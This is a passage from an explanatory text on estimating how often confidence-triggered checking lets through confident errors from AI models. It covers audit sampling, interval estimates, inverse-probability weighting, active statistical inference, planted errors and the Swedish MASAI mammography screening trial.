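A different sample might have contained 8 errors or 17. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *p̂* as the error rate in the sample, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

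$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here the error rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%, which means between 138 and 414 missed errors. Auditing four times as many answers and finding the same error rate would narrow the range to between 182 and 316.

The missed-error share also depends on the number of errors below the threshold. If the 560 errors found there are the only ones, the share is 240/800, or 30%, with a range of about 20% to 43%. The checker may have accepted some wrong answers, so the developer should also mark a sample of the flagged answers to confirm the 560.

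A share of 30% sounds alarming, but the checking rule may still favour skipping these answers. The check from our earlier example (*r* = 0.5, *h* = 0.02), applied to answers that are wrong 3% of the time, would change the accuracy of each by

$$0.03\times0.5-0.97\times0.02\approx-0.004$$

It would therefore do slightly more harm than good. Even if the true error rate were 5.2%, the gain would be only 0.007, far below the cost of 0.05. A perfect check would gain 0.03 per answer, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

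If the audit finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Under the *rule of three*, when *n* random answers contain no errors, the true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because an error rate of *p* would produce a clean sample with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean audit of 300 answers therefore rules out an error rate much above 1%, but a 1% rate would mean 80 errors in 8,000 answers.

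Researchers sometimes overlook this. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of a cervical cancer test. The study found no missed cancers, so it reported 100% sensitivity even after correcting for verification bias. They calculate that finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

A small audit is better than none, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often a trigger misses errors. In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), an automatic gate checked whether translated texts read fluently. A native speaker of Portuguese then reviewed two random samples of 60 texts each and found one error in each sample that the gate had passed. One of the two texts was fluent but had the wrong meaning. One error in 60 is 1.7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

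Confident errors tend to cluster, so it is important to divide an audit by subject, but doing so raises the same problem. If the 400 audited answers cover ten subjects equally, each subject gets only 40, and finding no errors in a subject rules out only error rates above roughly 7%. The developer also has to repeat the audit when the model or its questions change.

### Marking the audit

The audit is only as accurate as the source used to check the answers. Good sources include an answer key, a calculation, a document or an expert who hasn't seen the model's confidence. Asking the same model again isn't enough, since models often accept or repeat their own errors.

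Auditors may also judge an answer differently when they can see the system's explanation. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested a tool that recalculates the numbers in papers written by AI. AI auditors that could read how the tool had derived each number reported 40 errors. In a second audit of the contested items, auditors without that information disagreed with 17 of the 40.

Using an AI model as the marker takes less human time, but when errors are rare, its false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate of missed errors. Suppose a marker rejects 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. In our sample of 400, it would reject about 11 of the 12 wrong answers and 8 of the 388 right ones. Counting all 19 as errors would raise the estimate from 240 to about 370, even though the marker is right almost 98% of the time.

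If the developer knows the marker's detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *α*, the true error rate follows from the share of answers it flags, *q*:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyses AI markers using the same two rates and warns that high accuracy alone doesn't make a marker efficient. Uncertainty about the rates also affects the estimate. If the false-alarm rate in our example were 3% instead of 2%, the formula would give a true error rate of 1.9% instead of 3%. A simple precaution is to have a person review every answer the marker flags and a random sample of those it accepts.

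### Auditing some answers more than others

Marking takes a lot of work, so a developer may want to concentrate the audit on answers that seem more likely to be wrong. This is fine as long as every answer has some chance of selection and the developer records that chance. The developer then weights each error found by 1 divided by that answer's chance of selection, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. An error found at an audit rate of 10% counts as ten errors, and one found at 2% counts as fifty.

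Suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 unchecked answers are only just above the threshold, and the developer audits those at the higher rate.

| Confidence | Answers | Audited | Errors found | Weight of each error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 3,000 | 300 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Higher | 5,000 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 8,000 | 400 | 17 | – | 250 |

Without the weights, 17 errors in 400 would suggest 340 missed errors, because the audit deliberately favoured doubtful answers.

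However, concentrating the audit made this estimate less precise. If the true error rates are 5% and 2%, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between audits, is about 78 errors, compared with about 68 for auditing 400 answers at a uniform rate. The estimate varies more because the audit found only two errors in the bottom group, and finding one more or one fewer there would change the total by 50.

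*Active statistical inference* is a more developed version of this idea. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with a model's prediction for every case, then collect true labels mainly where the model is uncertain and use them to correct the predictions. To estimate an error rate, let *Yᵢ* be 1 if answer *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, let *fᵢ* be its predicted chance of being wrong, and let *πᵢ* be its chance of being audited. With *ξᵢ* equal to 1 for audited answers and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

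$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i+(Y_i-f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

An unaudited answer contributes its predicted chance of error. If the prediction and the audit rate are both 0.02, an audited answer contributes 49.02 if it is wrong and −0.98 if it is right. Individual contributions can be negative or greater than 1, but their average is correct even when the predictions are bad. In their experiments, Zrnic and Candès could save over 80% of the labels that standard methods needed.

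Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it very noisy. Its variance is

$$\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathbb{E}\!\left[(Y-f)^2\left(\frac1\pi-1\right)\right]\right)$$

The last factor is 19 at an audit rate of 5% and 999 at a rate of 0.1%. A confident error makes (*Y* − *f*)² close to 1, and an audit guided by confidence gives that answer a very small *π*, so the method is weakest on the errors that a trigger misses.

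Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this with a survey on approval of a presidential candidate. They trained the predicting model on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Choosing people to survey by those estimates then gave less precise results than choosing them at random. Their remedy is to mix the two audit rates:

$$\pi^{(\rho)}=(1-\rho)\,\pi+\rho\,\pi^{\text{uniform}}$$

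They estimate the best value of *ρ* from data and allow for mistakes in the estimated errors. If the method finds the best *ρ*, the result is at least as precise as either rule alone, given enough data. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning from data how strongly the audit rate should depend on uncertainty.

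The theory also explains why the concentrated audit in our example did badly. The best audit rate is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. For accurate predictions, that size is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the answer's chance of being wrong. Answers with a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore be audited at about 1.6 times the rate of answers with a 2% chance, but in our example they were audited at five times the rate. The best split would lower the standard error to 66, only slightly below the 68 from a uniform audit.

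A simulation by Cronin and Vickers shows how severe the problem can be. They generated 5,000 patients for whom a test had a true AUROC of 0.75, then verified 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. In five repetitions, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, depending largely on how many missed cases each repetition happened to include (zero, two, three or four). The estimates from 5,000 patients were about as precise as estimates from 100 patients who had all been verified.

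*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that models' stated confidence was badly calibrated but still useful for dividing answers into groups for human audits, which then estimated the true accuracy with little bias. The safest plan is to audit a fixed minimum share of the unchecked answers in every group and direct any extra effort to the groups with the most errors in earlier audits.

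### A controlled experiment

An audit counts confident errors, but finding which checking rule handles them best takes an experiment. The system can choose which answers to check by the model's confidence, by a prediction from the question alone, or at random. Under each method, the checker either sees the first answer or doesn't, as in the shown-or-hidden comparison described earlier. This gives six conditions, which must all use the same total compute.

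The developer could run it as follows:

1. Collect about 10,000 questions with known answers, and set aside others for choosing the confidence threshold and training the question-based predictor.
2. Have the model answer every question once, and record its answer and confidence.
3. Run both kinds of check on every answer, and record the result and the tokens used.
4. Calculate from these records what each of the six conditions would have produced for the same number of tokens.

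Step 3 takes a lot of work, but it removes verification bias because every answer has a known outcome. It also lets the developer test new rules later without running the model again, as long as the result of a check doesn't depend on why the system ran it. The developer would have to run the model separately with and without the knowledge that a check will follow to find out whether that knowledge changes its answers.

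As in the earlier comparisons, each method gets the same number of tokens, including any spent on the confidence score. If an answer-hidden check takes 3,000 tokens and a review of the first answer takes 1,500, three million tokens are enough for 1,000 checks or 2,000 reviews.

The results should show repairs and harmful changes separately for each level of initial confidence. The invented figures below, which continue our example, show why.

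| Initial confidence | Wrong answers | Repairs | Right answers | Harmful changes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 560 | 280 | 1,440 | 29 | +251 |
| Above the threshold | 240 | 24 | 7,760 | 155 | −131 |
| All answers | 800 | 304 | 9,200 | 184 | +120 |

The check repairs half of the doubtful errors but only a tenth of the confident ones, and checking the confident answers does more harm than good. Someone who saw only the bottom row, which combines the two groups, would see that the check repairs 38% of errors and conclude that checking everything helps.

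A result like this favours the confidence trigger, and so would the trigger clearly beating both the lottery and the question-based rule with the same amount of checking. The results would support advance budgets if the check fixed confident errors about as often as doubtful ones, and if there were enough confident errors to justify the extra checks. If the question-based rule beat the trigger but the lottery didn't, the useful evidence would be in the question, and there would be no need to wait for the answer.

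Comparing the shown and hidden conditions helps the developer interpret the other results. If confident errors remain when the checker sees the first answer, but a fresh attempt often corrects them, the developer should hide the first answer from the checker, whichever rule selects the checks. If confident errors remain after both kinds of check, neither rule will help much until the system has a better check, such as a search or a calculator.

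The main difficulty is getting enough confident errors. An experiment needs a little over 200 of them in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a repair rate of 15% from one of 26%. If 3% of confident answers are wrong, that means about 7,000 confident answers per group. Running both checks on the same answers, as in step 3, removes the need for a second group.

### Planting errors

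A developer who can't collect enough natural errors can create some. The simplest way is to replace a right answer with a known wrong one and see whether the checker notices. This tests the checker but not the trigger. The model didn't choose the planted answer, so the answer's tokens will usually have low probabilities, and a trigger based on those probabilities would catch it too easily. Planted answers may also be easier to reject, as another model's wrong answers were for Gemma in the trivia experiment described earlier.

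A better test is therefore to plant the cause of an error and let the model make the mistake itself. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used questions that depend on a special definition, such as a new meaning for a common word, and withheld the definition. The developer knows the right answer, but the model has no information showing that the usual meaning is wrong.

The study then tested three warning signals on DeepSeek V4 Flash: disagreement among ten samples, the entropy of those samples' votes, and stated confidence. Over all 456 invented questions, each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words with new meanings, the AUROCs were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.46, so stated confidence did no better than chance. Another model, Jev, gave confidence scores that also predicted its errors poorly when it lacked the definition (AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66), but predicted them well when it had the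 definition. A trigger tested only on questions that include all the necessary information could therefore look much safer than it is.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

Planting errors tests a trigger only on errors the developer has thought of. Researchers call confident errors that nobody anticipated *unknown unknowns*. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) notes that the usual approach is to ask outside experts to help find them. Attenberg and colleagues (2015), for example, invited people to look for cases that a model would get confidently wrong, and gave larger rewards for errors the model was more confident about.

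A program can also direct the search. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) first divide cases into groups with similar features and confidence. The program then has a person mark a few cases from different groups. It takes more cases from groups where errors turn up, while still trying others. This works best when errors share a cause, such as a kind of case missing from the training data, because finding one then helps find others. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates a similar search for language models, writing new test questions and grouping the failures it finds.

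An audit in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) divided a Qwen model's answers into groups. In one group of 510 answers, average confidence was 0.92, but only about 1% of the answers were right. They averaged 1,023.9 tokens, and a rule that flagged answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picked out almost the same set in separate data. The model had probably reached its token limit and stopped before finishing. A confidence trigger would have let these answers through, but a program can catch them by counting tokens.

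A search can't replace a random audit, because it targets cases where errors seem likely. If it finds errors in 40% of the cases it examines, the overall error rate could still be very different. But once a search has identified a suspicious group, the developer can audit a random sample of that group to estimate its error rate, or send the whole group to be checked regardless of confidence.

### A trial with 106,000 women

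MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is an example of how to test a rule that reduces checking. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI scored each image before any radiologist had looked at it, so the score couldn't depend on how confident the radiologist was. If the image is the question and the radiologist's reading is the answer, the score set the amount of checking from the question, before there was an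 answer. The trial compared this with two readings for every examination.

Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 244 cancers there, compared with 203 in the other group. Of the 244 cancers, 208 were in examinations with a score of 10, and only 36 were among the 36,815 examinations with lower scores. Verification bias could make the low scores look safer than they were. The low-scoring images had only one reader, who also knew that the score was low, so cancers in them were less likely to be found.

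To find the missed cancers, the researchers waited for *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Symptoms usually lead to these diagnoses, whatever score the AI gave, so interval cancers reveal misses in both groups without anyone rechecking the images.

| | AI sets the number of readers | Two readers for everyone |
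|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These rates come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, and their ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, so the trial met its target. It didn't show that the AI procedure reduced interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

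The third row is the medical counterpart of the missed-error share. Screening missed 19.5% of cancers in one group and 26.2% in the other. This share can mislead because it falls when screening finds extra cancers that would never have caused symptoms, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Those extra cancers don't change the interval cancer rate.

Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so they aren't all mistakes either. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31%. Because MASAI assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of unavoidable cases. But those cases pull the ratio towards 1 and make the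 target easier to meet. If only 31% of interval cancers were avoidable, a 20% rise in the total would mean about 64% more avoidable misses.

Interval cancers also show how much verification bias can exaggerate a risk score's accuracy. In a study of past screenings, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. Testing the update only on cancers that screening had found would have shown a clear improvement, even though it was no better at flagging the ones that screening had missed.

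MASAI can't show how much of its result came from changing the number of readers. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores, and for scores of 8 to 10 they saw marks on suspicious areas. The scores and marks may have helped them find more cancers, while the reduction in readings may have led them to miss some. Separating the two effects would require more groups, such as one in which the AI sets the number of readers but the radiologists don't see its output. For the same reason, the experiment with six conditions separates the choice of checks from what the checker sees.

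*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes another trial, in which an AI system selected women who were at high risk despite a normal mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This suggests that a second signal can find cases worth rechecking among those that have already passed. But the trial can't show how many cancers were missed in total, because the comparison didn't include women whom the AI rated as low risk.

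Some AI errors also become apparent without checking, as when a forecast proves wrong or a software fix fails in use. A developer can then copy the design of the Swedish trial by randomly assigning tasks to two checking rules and counting later failures under each. The developer doesn't have to mark the answers, but the comparison works only if failures are equally likely to be noticed under both rules.
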